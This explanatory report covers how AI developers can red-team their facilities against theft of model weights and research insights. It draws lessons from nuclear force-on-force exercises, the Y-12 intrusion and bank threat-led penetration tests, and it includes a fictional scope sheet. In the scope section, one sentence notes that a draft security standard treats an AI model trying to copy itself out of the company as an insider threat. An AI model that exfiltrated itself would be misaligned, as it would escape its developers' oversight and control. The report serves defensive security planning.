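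A red team's success is also stronger evidence than its failure. If ten people with a borrowed account reach the target in twelve weeks, a state that could obtain such an account very probably could too. Their failure would be only weak evidence that the facility meets SL5, because a state would have more time and could exploit unknown software flaws.

Defenders sometimes dismiss a damaging result because the testers "were given the keys". To prevent this, the company can write down beforehand what access it will grant and why the chosen adversary could have obtained it. It can also have the testers try to get the access unaided, and grant it only if they fail by an agreed date. The company then learns something about both how hard the access is to get and what an adversary could do with it.

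### What goes into the scope

The first step is to choose which assets the test will target. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the models themselves, research and software that would help a rival build similar models, input data (which an attacker could poison) and outputs (which a rival could use to copy a model's abilities). They want to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. A test of whether someone can steal the weights covers only part of this list. Such a test should normally include the cryptographic keys that protect the weights, since an attacker needs them to use an encrypted copy. Their draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against it to a later version.

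Algorithmic knowledge is much harder to test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "algorithmic insights" as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They report that between 2012 and 2023 such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which works out to a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computers, data and engineers to benefit much from a stolen technique. A well-equipped rival could apply that technique to every model it builds afterwards. The likely thief may therefore be different for techniques than for weights.

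For that study, 20 experts took part in a workshop or answered in writing, and rated which attackers could carry out each form of theft. The final catalogue has 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, including surveillance, former employees, and drawing out information in conversation. The experts were most worried about attacks that work through people, and thought that even amateurs could carry out several of the 44. These ratings are the opinions of a small group, but ideas do leak in conversation, so a red team's failure to reach a server shows very little about whether the researchers' knowledge is safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its insights. It would then need separate tests with separate adversaries.

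The developer must also decide which places the test covers. Although the SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one building, the wider secure network can extend to offices and other data centres. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, so the journey is also part of the site. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far sites may share power, cooling and fire suppression, and a landlord often runs all three. Landlords, cloud hosts and other suppliers matter because a developer cannot authorise an attack on a building or network that belongs to someone else. It needs each owner's written consent, which may take months to get.

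The team can test live systems or a replica. A replica is safer and suits any test that might damage equipment or interrupt service. But engineers build a replica from what they believe about the live system, so it can miss faults they don't know about. A replica that followed the intended design would probably not have revealed that Anthropic's biology filters were off for some contractors. Tests of whether people notice and respond also need the real staff on an ordinary day.

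The NRC tells nuclear plants in advance about a mock assault, partly for safety and partly so that one set of guards can protect the plant while another takes part. The exercise therefore shows how guards perform when they are ready. Details of the plan can also leak. GAO watched one exercise in which guards may have done better because they had learned some of them. An AI company can keep the date of a network test from almost everyone, but somebody on site has to know enough about a physical test to prevent injuries, especially if the guards are armed. Organisations commonly tell staff that tests happen during the year but give the details only to a control team, the few people in the organisation who oversee the test and can stop it.

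The scope also includes exclusions and stopping points. Some exclusions, such as employees' homes and families, are there for legal or ethical reasons, and others protect customers or neighbouring tenants. The company should give a reason for each exclusion and note which real attacker would ignore it. Stopping points are events that require the team to halt, such as coming within reach of the real weights or finding signs of a genuine intruder. The rules of engagement, a signed document setting out what the team may do, make these limits binding.

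### Stand-in targets

No test should require anyone to take the real weights. The team instead targets a stand-in, a harmless object or file that represents them. The Congressional Research Service explains that mock attackers in nuclear exercises similarly only simulate damage to a "target set" of safety equipment. For an AI developer, the stand-in could be a file of random numbers stored beside the weights or a sealed, numbered box in the server room.

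The stand-in is useful only if it has the same protection as the real weights. If it sits on a less guarded server, reaching it doesn't show that anyone could reach the weights. If the defenders know which file is the dummy, they may ignore an alarm they would otherwise have answered. A tiny marker file can show that someone could reach the weights, but it would not test the SL5 draft's physical limit on outgoing data. To learn whether anyone could remove the weights, the company needs a stand-in of realistic size or a separate measurement.

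### A worked scope sheet

Corran AI is a fictional developer with a city office and one leased hall in a data centre. It wants to test how well it would withstand RAND's SL3 attacker, and has written a one-page scope sheet. For the test, Corran combines the gang and the insider, which RAND lists separately at that level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Could a criminal group with one bribed employee steal the weights of Corran's strongest model? |
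| Adversary | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, one insider with no direct access to the weights |
| Access granted | One ordinary staff account and building pass, made for the test; floor plans of both sites |
| Objective 1 | Reach a full-size stand-in file stored under the same protection as the weights |
| Objective 2 | Move the stand-in to an agreed machine outside Corran's control |
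| Objective 3 | Reach a sealed, numbered box in the leased hall |
| In scope | The office; the leased hall; the landlord's entrances, reception and guards, with the landlord's written consent; Corran's live network and cloud accounts; staff and on-site contractors |
| Exclusions | The real weights and keys; other tenants; homes, families and personal accounts; real bribes, threats or violence; power, cooling and fire systems |
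| Notice | A general announcement to staff that tests take place each year; dates known only to a control team of four, including one person from the landlord |
| Duration | Twelve weeks, with a review at week six |
| Stopping points | Any objective reached; possible contact with the real weights; risk of injury; signs of a genuine intruder; an order from any member of the control team |
| Success for the red team | Any objective reached, with a record of how far the team got on the others |
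| Success for the defenders | Detection before objective 2 or 3, a correct report within one hour, and action that would have stopped the theft |
| Limits of the result | No evidence about leading states, sabotage, algorithmic knowledge, or an insider who can already read the weights |

After reaching an objective, the red team pauses while the control team decides whether it may go on to the next. The red team and the defenders can both succeed, because guards may catch an intruder who has reached the stand-in file but not yet removed it. Corran has also recorded on the sheet that it lent an account, so nobody can later present the result as proof that an outsider could, or could not, get in without help.

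### How a scope goes wrong

Suppose Corran's security manager prefers an easier test. The manager could change the target from the strongest model to an old one on a research server, which the team can attack without disturbing anyone. Even if the team worked carefully, the board might then hear that "the weights" had withstood a red team, although nobody had tried to reach the strongest model's weights.

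Corran could easily leave out the landlord for more innocent reasons. The landlord's lawyers are slow, its guards work for another company, and the lease may forbid testing. But if Corran gives up and tests only the office, it learns nothing about the people who control the gate to its servers. Corran should negotiate the right to test before it signs a lease, while it can still choose another building.

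The worst scope is one that excludes the site's real weaknesses. The people who draft it usually know what those weaknesses are, and each exclusion can sound sensible by itself. They might exclude an old system because engineers will replace it next year, and contractors because another firm employs them. A real thief would ignore both exclusions. The IAEA wants officials to record why they excluded an adversary and to reconsider when new information undermines the reason. A developer can apply the same rule to systems and people. Someone who is not responsible for the site's defences should approve the list of exclusions. The red team should also be able to state in its report which exclusions it would have ignored in a real attack.

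## Mock attacks on nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on American nuclear power plants since 1991 and now reports the results to Congress every year. AI developers publish nothing comparable about their sites. The nuclear record shows how to run a realistic test of a guarded site, and how a site can do well in its tests but still fail.

### How an NRC inspection works

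A force-on-force inspection takes about four weeks, two of them on site, according to the NRC. Inspectors spend the first week planning. They tour the plant and study its protective strategy, the plan for where guards stand and how they respond to an attack. They also run tabletop drills, working through attacks on a model of the site and discussing what the police and federal agencies would do. They then write attack scenarios aimed at suspected weaknesses, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

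The attackers' objective in each scenario is a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the coolant from the spent fuel pool. They have to disable everything in the set because a plant can usually survive the loss of one part.

A trained mock adversary team turns the scenarios into a detailed plan, which the inspectors approve and pass to the plant's managers. During the next two weeks (three from 2027), the team rehearses while the managers arrange the simulations and the controllers who will supervise the exercise. The managers can object to anything they consider unrealistic or outside the design basis threat. Because they know the plan in advance, the exercise is a fair test only if they keep it from the guards.

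In the final week, the guards and the mock attackers carry guns that fire blanks and laser beams, and wear sensors that register a hit. Explosives are simulated, and controllers follow each participant. The exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, so if they stop it early, the inner defences are not tested, as GAO pointed out in its 2006 audit.

The NRC scores each exercise in one of four ways:

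- effective, if the guards carried out the protective strategy and protected the target set;
- marginal, if they saved the set as a whole but the attackers disabled part of it first;
- ineffective, if the attackers disabled the whole set;
- indeterminate, if something distorted the exercise so badly that nobody can tell who would have won.

The NRC judged a 2014 exercise indeterminate even though the guards stopped the mock attackers. The guards used a position that they had planned and practised but that was not in the plant's written strategy, so the NRC could not count the result as a success for that strategy.

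If the attackers disable a complete target set and the inspectors conclude that the strategy is inadequate, the plant must normally put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave, although the NRC may allow a day or two. The protection stays until the plant has a permanent solution, and NRC staff check that it works.

GAO observed mock attacks at one nuclear plant. Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three scenarios and reached their targets in two. However, it was unclear whether the guards had hit them first, because the laser equipment had problems and the plant had used volunteers without a security background as controllers. The inspectors stayed until the plant had installed more security equipment. The owner said it spent another $37 million over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

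### The results and why they are hard to compare

Plants did badly in the programme that ran from 1991 to 2001. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47 per cent, had failed to stop the mock attackers. Edwin Lyman is director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and has long criticised the NRC.

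GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on 80 evaluations the NRC had carried out by September 2001. Plants had up to a year's notice, and many used it to train their guards or to add guards, barriers and defensive positions. Plants lost at least one exercise in 10 (22 per cent) of the 45 evaluations whose reports mentioned such preparation, and in 19 (54 per cent) of the other 35, where they apparently relied on the defences in their security plans.

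These figures probably understate the gap. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants used more guards than their security plans required, by an average of 80 per cent. If that is right, at least seven of the 35 plants that seemed to rely on their normal defences also had extra guards. Plants could send the extra guards away afterwards, because the NRC could hold them only to their written plans. Many of the results therefore reflect more security than the plants had on an ordinary day.

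In other ways, the old exercises were too easy. The attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in attack tactics, and most participants carried rubber guns, so controllers had to guess who had hit whom. The NRC never used every capability in its design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that if it had, the guards would have lost so often that the programme might have been shut down.

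The NRC redesigned the exercises after the attacks of September 2001, with trained attackers, laser equipment and a stronger adversary. In 2014, it ran 23 inspections, including four repeat visits. In one exercise the mock attackers destroyed a complete target set, and the result of another was indeterminate. An inspection normally consists of two exercises, so the failure rate per exercise was lower than one in 23.

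The NRC's latest figures, in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, cover 2025. The NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants and one at a fuel facility that handles weapons-usable material. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because Congress had not passed a budget.

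| Period | What the count covers | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | Plants | Long notice, extra guards, untrained attackers, mostly rubber guns | 27 of 57 failed |
| 1991–2001 | Evaluations, each with several exercises | The same | 29 of 80 included at least one defeat |
| 2014 | Inspections, normally with two exercises each | Trained attackers, laser equipment, a stronger adversary | One target set lost in 23 inspections; one exercise indeterminate |
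| 2025 | Single exercises | Similar to 2014 | 2 of 33 ineffective, 1 marginal |

It would be wrong to conclude from the table that the failure rate fell from 47 per cent to 6. The older figures count a plant as a failure if it lost any of its exercises, whereas the 2025 figure counts each exercise separately. If a plant has a chance p of losing each exercise, and the exercises are independent, its chance of losing at least one of n is

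1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a plant has a 15 per cent chance of losing each of four exercises, its chance of losing at least one is 48 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a plant could lose few of its exercises and still be likely to fail the evaluation. The two older counts also do not fit together well. Subtracting one from the other leaves only two failures in the last 23 evaluations, so Lyman and GAO may have defined failure differently.

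The attackers also became more capable, which should have led to more defeats, but plants hired more guards and built stronger barriers. Security very probably did improve, and Lyman agrees that it improved significantly, but he says 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. The published figures cannot show how much of the change came from better defences and how much from a different test. One year's results are also a small sample, and two defeats in 33 exercises are compatible with an underlying failure rate of about 1 to 20 per cent.

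The NRC's public ratings give less information than the exercise scores. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, meaning that the mock attackers won, with no more than two in any year. It rated the resulting findings "green", which means very low security significance.

Plants rarely lose these mock attacks, but the losses are a good argument for continuing to test. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses they could not have found by reading security plans, even at plants they have tested several times. The agency nevertheless plans to stop running the exercises itself after 2028 and to watch the plants run their own.

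### How the Department of Energy tests its weapons sites

The US Department of Energy owns the sites that make and store nuclear weapons materials, and its Office of Enterprise Assessments runs "performance tests" on them. These include force-on-force exercises, and the department's *EA-20 Appraisal Guide* (2026) also lists limited-scope and limited-notice tests. In a limited-scope test, according to an older department glossary, assessors examine a particular skill, procedure or piece of equipment, and can interrupt or redirect events to collect data. An AI developer could use the same approach to check one alarm or guard post between larger exercises.

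In 2003, GAO found that the department's practice was stricter than the NRC's in several respects. The department's rules called for a force-on-force exercise at every site each year, while the NRC held one at each plant about once every eight years. The department tested the full design basis threat and often went beyond it. Sites could strengthen their defences before an exercise, as nuclear plants did, but they had to make the improvements permanent, and inspectors returned to check.

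The attackers came from a standing team of guards drawn from all Department of Energy sites and trained to think like an adversary. The department still has such a team and issued the *EA CAT Program Manual* (2025) for it. The scenarios come from a catalogue that each site's own analysts write and a federal security official approves.

Live tests are expensive, so sites first simulate attacks on a computer and then check selected results in the field. A live test at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a uranium site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $50,000 to $85,000, according to *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General. The office, which is the department's internal watchdog, investigated because a test there in June 2003 had gone suspiciously well.

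Computer simulations had predicted that Y-12's guards would clearly lose two of the four scenarios, but they won all four. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that two guards who took part had seen the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the investigators concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

Several current and former guards said that similar leaks had gone on since the mid-1980s. The investigators found the guards credible but had no documents to support their claims, and two employees whom the guards accused denied it. The investigators also criticised the site for letting the company that supplied the guards help plan the tests. The case came to light because the site had a prediction to compare with the result, which gave the manager more reason to question the four victories.

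### The intrusion at Y-12

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three people cut through the fences around Y-12's store of highly enriched uranium and defaced the outside of the building. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published within weeks, found failures at several levels.

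The alarms went off, but the guards responded badly. One officer inside the building checked the area with a type of camera that the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the trespassers visible in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance, because workers often turned up at night without notice. The first officer to reach the scene noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender, and then failed to secure the area.

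A fixed camera covering the place where the trespassers entered had been out of service for about six months. Another device had a feature that would probably have revealed them at once, but it was not working, and nobody knew how long it had been off. Staff had tested only whether the device was sending a signal. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. They relied on sending officers to look whenever an alarm sounded, and a senior official thought this practice and frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent.

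Responsibility was also divided. One contractor ran and tested the alarms and cameras, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had identified each fault and arranged a substitute. One official said he had been told not to evaluate how the contractors did their work.

Y-12 had nevertheless received good ratings since at least 2010. Federal managers based these largely on quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012, two months before the intrusion, federal assessors tested the site and concluded that its systems were very likely to detect an intruder. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute this, but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. The alarms did sound in July, so the assessors may well have been right about them, but they had not tested whether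 the guards would respond properly.

The intrusion shows that good results for one part of a site can hide weaknesses in the rest. An exercise that began with an unexpected alarm at night and continued until the guards had someone in custody might have exposed several of these failures, because the equipment, the guards and both contractors would have had to work together.

Y-12 repaired much of the equipment, and the government moved the guards' contract under the company that ran the site. But leaks, an old problem, disrupted the federal inspection that followed. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, an inspector found a copy of a planned test of the guards in a patrol vehicle the day before the test, and the inspectors had to rewrite it.

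Integrating the site's systems took longer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting the requirement to integrate its security and access control systems, as quoted in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, an American watchdog group.

### What an AI data centre can borrow

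AI developers should be careful when applying the idea of a target set to model weights. Backup systems protect a nuclear plant because saboteurs have to disable all of them, but extra copies of model weights make theft easier because a thief needs only one. If attackers have a one-in-five chance of success against each item, and the attempts are independent, their chance of disabling all three of a plant's backup systems is 0.2^3, or less than 1 per cent, while their chance of stealing at least one of three copies is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 per cent.

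The idea still applies to what a thief needs to use one encrypted copy: the file, the key and a way to get both out. The NRC's "marginal" score is a useful template, because a team that gets the file but not the key has still found a serious weakness.

Simulated combat is the part of nuclear exercises that transfers least well to AI facilities. A nuclear plant has armed guards who are supposed to defeat the attackers themselves, whereas most data centres have no armed response and depend on the police. A mock gun battle at a data centre would be dangerous and would only confirm that unarmed guards cannot stop armed robbers. The robbery in Chicago shows that the threat is real, but a developer can test its defences more cheaply by measuring delay and response times. If robbers need eight minutes to remove a server after the first alarm and the police take fifteen to arrive, the site has to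 delay the robbers longer or raise the alarm earlier. A tabletop drill with the local police would show whether the fifteen-minute estimate is realistic.

An inventory check can reveal stolen uranium or stolen hardware, but not copied model weights, because the original file stays in place. An attacker can also transfer the copy over a network for weeks without an intruder entering the site. An exercise with an agreed start time and a second shift of guards is poorly suited to testing for this kind of theft. Unlike guards at a nuclear plant, however, the defenders can cut the outgoing connection. A test should therefore measure how long they take to notice the transfer, and whether the person on duty has the authority to stop it.

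The NRC inspects cybersecurity separately from its mock assaults, so it does not offer a model for combining physical and cyber attacks in one test. A plant can do well in both inspections without anyone having tested what happens when attackers use a network intrusion to help a physical assault. The cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, according to the NRC, which expects the number to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature.

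The nuclear rules on fair testing transfer more easily. Y-12's guard contractor eventually required exercises to start with guards wherever they happened to be at a given moment, which made it harder to bring in reinforcements. A developer can do the same with its guards and security analysts. It can also require that any improvement made for a test be kept, and write down the result it expects so that staff will question a surprising success.

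Like Anthropic's biology filters, Y-12's faulty device was in place but not working, and a tester would have had to trigger it to discover this. The division between Y-12's contractors is also relevant to Corran, the fictional developer, because Corran's landlord employs the guards while Corran's own staff watch the network. If a door alarm sounds at night, each group may assume that the other is dealing with it. Corran needs at least one test that starts with such an alarm and ends only when someone has found the cause.

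Corran would find it harder to copy the NRC's rule that a plant must have temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. The NRC can fine a plant or order it to shut down, but a red team hired by Corran can only recommend fixes. Before the test, Corran could commit to taking the affected servers offline or moving the weights if the team finds a serious weakness that Corran cannot fix at once. It would also need to settle this with the landlord, since a faulty door may not belong to Corran.

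## Threat-led penetration tests in finance and government

Nuclear regulators test a site's guards and inspect its computer security separately. Financial regulators make large banks hire a red team that spends months trying to break into live computer systems without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. The red team may also deceive employees and sometimes enter buildings, so these tests are closer than the nuclear exercises to full-spectrum red teaming.

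The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains CBEST, the threat-led penetration testing scheme that British regulators have run since 2014. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a similar scheme, which the euro area's central banks maintain and any European authority can adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires the European Union's most important financial firms to undergo such tests. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took effect in July 2025 and closely follows TIBER-EU.

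### How a test runs under DORA

Under DORA, public authorities decide which firms to test. The European Commission gives them a starting list: banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, clearing houses, and the largest trading venues and insurers. An authority can excuse a listed firm if the firm's importance and risks do not justify a test, and can add firms of other kinds. Each chosen firm must undergo a test at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval. The European Central Bank is the authority for the euro area's most significant banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

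A firm has three months from the authority's notice to submit a project plan and name the leader of its control team. Within six months it must submit a board-approved scope document that lists every critical function and gives a reason for each one left out of the test. The authority must also approve the document. A bank would therefore find it harder than Corran, the fictional AI developer, to quietly test something unimportant and report a good result.

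Outside intelligence specialists then spend about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers. They propose scenarios, and the leader of the control team chooses at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios must cover service interruption, data corruption and exposure of confidential information. No more than one may involve a threat that the intelligence does not yet support. An AI developer would probably need more of these speculative scenarios, because there are few known attempts at weight theft to study.

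The red team then attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks and reports to the control team and the authority every week. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets it move to the next stage. The red team plans possible leg-ups in advance, and its report lists the ones it received so readers can see which stages it completed without help. If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority has to approve. As a last resort, the red team and the defenders can finish the exercise together.

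When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks, the defenders write their own report on what they detected at each step of the attack, and the two sides replay the test together. They also work together on weaknesses that the test revealed or could not reach, which is called purple teaming.

The replay can show why nobody stopped the red team. Testers usually can't tell on their own whether the alarm failed to sound or an analyst saw it and dismissed it. At Y-12, the guards misjudged working alarms, so better alarms would not have fixed that mistake.

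Once the authority has accepted both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, the staff responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The authority then issues an attestation, which confirms that the test followed the rules. It records the dates, the functions tested and the documents that the authority examined, but need not include the result. A bank can therefore receive the same attestation whether the testers reached every target or none. If an AI developer published such an attestation, readers could easily mistake this evidence of a proper test for proof that the developer's weights were safe.

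The process would take about 60 weeks if a firm used all the time available: 26 for preparation, 4 for intelligence, 12 for the minimum attack period, 10 for replay and 8 for the remediation plan. This excludes the time the authority takes to approve documents.

### CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA side by side

CBEST follows much the same sequence. British regulators choose most of the firms, but a firm can ask for a test, and regulators can request one after a security incident. The Bank of England suggests 6 weeks for preparation, 10 for intelligence, 14 for the testing phase and 4 for closure. These add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but the average test takes 9 to 12 months. Regulators then track the repairs for another 6 to 12 months, and sometimes longer.

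The British and European schemes differ in how involved a firm's supervisors are in the test. In CBEST, the regulator's team includes the firm's supervisors, who use the results to assess its security. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same firm while the test lasts. A firm may be more candid with an official who is not also judging it, but a supervisor who has watched the attack is better placed to notice when the firm's fixes do not address the weaknesses found.

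Under CBEST, the Bank of England also makes testing companies responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect that a firm has rigged a test by excluding weak systems from the scope, warning its defenders or pressing for a more lenient report. Such a duty might have exposed the leaks at Y-12 sooner. Under TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager can invalidate a test for foul play or a loss of secrecy, and the firm then gets no attestation.

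| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms that UK regulators choose, or that volunteer with their agreement | Firms that an authority invites or orders to take part | Important financial firms that an authority identifies |
| How often | When regulators request it | Normally every three years | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months |
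| Active testing | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks if the test is to count under DORA | At least 12 weeks |
| Physical entry | May be out of scope | In-person deception possible after legal review | Testers must have the skill, but need not use it |
| Deceiving staff | Among the most common scenarios in 2025 | Possible, within limits set in the test plan | Possible, within limits set in the test plan |
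| Outcome | Remediation plan that regulators supervise; no pass or fail | Remediation plan and attestation; no pass or fail | Remediation plan and attestation |

### Physical entry, deception and insiders

In all three schemes, the red team's targets are in computer systems. The European Commission defines a "flag", the thing the testers try to reach, as an objective in the systems that support an important function, so the sealed box in Corran's leased hall would not count as one. Testers may enter a building or fool an employee, but only to get to a system.

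DORA's technical standards come close to requiring physical tests but do not. A team of outside testers must know about physical penetration and social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or access). The intelligence report must cover ways into the firm's premises "where relevant". A bank can satisfy both rules without having testers try to enter its buildings. DORA itself mentions physical security reviews only among its examples for a firm's ordinary testing programme, alongside questionnaires and software scans.

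TIBER-EU covers people as well as technology. The European Central Bank lists activities that need legal review before testers use them, including sending people into the organisation under false pretences and deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in person. Contracts should forbid testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. The bank's *TIBER Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also requires each plan to set ethical limits on deception and explain how the testers will protect people's privacy.

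British regulators are the most explicit that a test may leave out physical attacks. The Bank of England gives them as an example of a scenario that can fall outside CBEST, and encourages firms to explore such scenarios separately. However, every test must at least analyse and discuss an attack by a malicious employee and one through a supplier. To make an insider scenario realistic, the Bank suggests that testers use real user profiles and working devices, and that some staff or suppliers take part. As with any test that gives testers an insider's access, the result shows only what a corrupt employee could do.

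All three schemes therefore allow a team to combine network intrusion, deception and insider access, but none guarantees a test of the building's physical security. An AI developer that copied one of them would need to add at least one objective that the team can reach only by physically entering the building.

### What the British tests found in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises the findings of 13 tests on banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers imitated foreign states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their scenarios most often involved a compromised supplier, an attacker deceiving staff or a disloyal employee.

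Regulators sorted the weaknesses into five groups: infrastructure and data, identity and access, detection and response, network design, and staff culture. Several of these weaknesses would matter a great deal at a company that holds model weights. Some firms were poor at noticing data leaving their networks. Some did not adequately separate the systems used to develop software from those that run the business. Helpdesks sometimes did little or nothing to check who was asking for help, and some employees routinely kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders.

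These are ordinary failings, and they persisted in a sector that regulators have tested in this way for more than ten years. Young AI companies have grown much faster and face no such regime, so they very likely share some of them. The same financial firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target, so a firm can evidently be good at collecting warnings about attackers and still store its passwords where an attacker would look for them.

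None of the five groups of findings concerns doors, guards or buildings. The published findings are a selection, so some testers may have entered premises, but the grouping suggests that physical security plays a small part in CBEST.

The Bank of England also counted 469 successful tactics across the tests, an average of 36 per firm. The count is hard to interpret without the number of attempts or the number of targets that the testers reached. The findings also don't show how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, only which weaknesses were common enough to mention. The NRC publishes how many of its mock attacks succeed, so outsiders can at least estimate a failure rate for nuclear plants. A regulator of AI developers would also have to decide how much to publish, but if it tested only four or five companies, readers could probably guess which one had a given weakness, such as careless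 helpdesk staff.

### CISA's tests of American organisations

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests of federal agencies and of companies that provide essential services. It has published detailed accounts of a few, without naming the organisations.

In early 2023, CISA began a test of a civilian federal agency without warning its defenders. The testers imitated a hostile state and went undetected for about five months, then worked with the defenders to improve the agency's security. According to CISA's July 2024 advisory, the agency took more than two weeks to repair one known flaw after the testers reported it to their contacts there. Responsibility for the network was divided among several teams, and slow internal procedures kept defenders from acting on what they saw. The testers also used a trusted connection to move into another organisation's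 network. An AI developer that links its systems to those of a cloud company or research partner has a similar problem, because its defenders cannot monitor the other organisation's network.

In November 2024, CISA described a three-month test of a critical infrastructure organisation. The defenders found signs of the early intrusion but failed to act on them promptly, and the testers went on to reach several sensitive business systems. The organisation's security staff had already identified a weakness, but its leaders gave it low priority because they misjudged how likely an attacker was to use it and how much harm would follow.

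The testers had first got in using access that an earlier security tester had left behind. A test can make an organisation less safe if nobody cleans up afterwards. The European Commission requires testers to remove everything they installed and to delete the passwords and keys they obtained. At an AI facility, the control team should check this itself, since access left behind could let an attacker reach the weights.

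In both CISA accounts, defenders had useful information but lacked either the authority or the urgency to use it. A penetration test of the same equipment would probably not have revealed this. Because CISA chose which tests to publish, the accounts do not show how often organisations fail to notice an intruder.

CISA's capacity to run such tests has become less certain. In early 2025 it ended contracts that supported its red-team work, and press reports that March put the job losses at more than 100. CISA denied laying off its red team. It said that it had cut contracts to remove duplication and that the team was still operating. The agency as a whole lost about a third of its staff during 2025. An American AI developer that hopes to borrow government testers may find that no team is available.

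### The audit of nuclear cybersecurity inspections

Government inspectors can also look for weaknesses without attacking anything. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026) examined how the NRC checks computer security at the country's 55 operating nuclear power plants. Inspectors send a plant their first questions 120 days before they arrive. They study its policies, select some systems to examine more closely, and then spend a week touring the plant and interviewing staff. They check whether the plant has carried out its approved security plan, so the inspection is closer to an audit than a red-team test.

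The auditors judged the programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive". They used "robust" to mean that it has qualified inspectors, sound procedures and enough resources. Their judgement is therefore about the quality of the NRC's inspections, and does not mean that the plants could stop a capable attacker.

The auditors also found repetitive work, vague rules on how inspectors keep their qualifications, and staff who recorded their hours inaccurately. Their most useful finding for AI security is that the NRC had not explained well enough how to evaluate the 147 security controls plants have to apply, so inspectors and plants interpreted them differently. The SL5 draft is also a long list of controls and could lead to similar disputes. The auditors made nine recommendations.

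Meanwhile, the NRC is cutting back its cybersecurity inspections. In May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry. From 2026 it inspects each plant every three years instead of every two, which cuts the annual number of inspections from 27 to 19. Each team has also shrunk from four people to three, with one outside specialist instead of two. Together, these changes cut the number of places on inspection teams by almost half, from 108 a year to 57.

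Inspectors identified hundreds of deficiencies in the two rounds of inspections since 2022, and 8 of the 24 qualified inspectors have less than a year of experience. Fewer inspections may still be enough if the plants' programmes are maturing as the NRC expects. But fewer findings in the next few years could mean either better security or less inspection, and the NRC will need other evidence, such as a red-team test, to tell which.

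### What an AI developer would have to change

The threat-led penetration test fits an AI developer's networks better than the other testing models described so far. Like a bank, a developer runs large systems that it cannot easily copy for a test, and it needs to know whether its staff would notice a patient intruder. During a live test, banks worry mainly that testers will interrupt payments or damage records. For a developer, the main danger is a leak of the real weights, because it could not recover from that. It could recover from a disrupted training run, even if it lost days of expensive computing.

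DORA has a good way to include suppliers in tests. When a financial firm relies on an outside technology company for an important function, their contract must require the supplier to take part in the firm's threat-led tests. Corran could put the same clause in its lease and its cloud contracts. If a test might harm a supplier's other customers, DORA also allows several financial firms to test the supplier jointly. AI developers that rent space from the same data-centre company could do the same, but they would have to accept that competitors would learn about a weakness they share.

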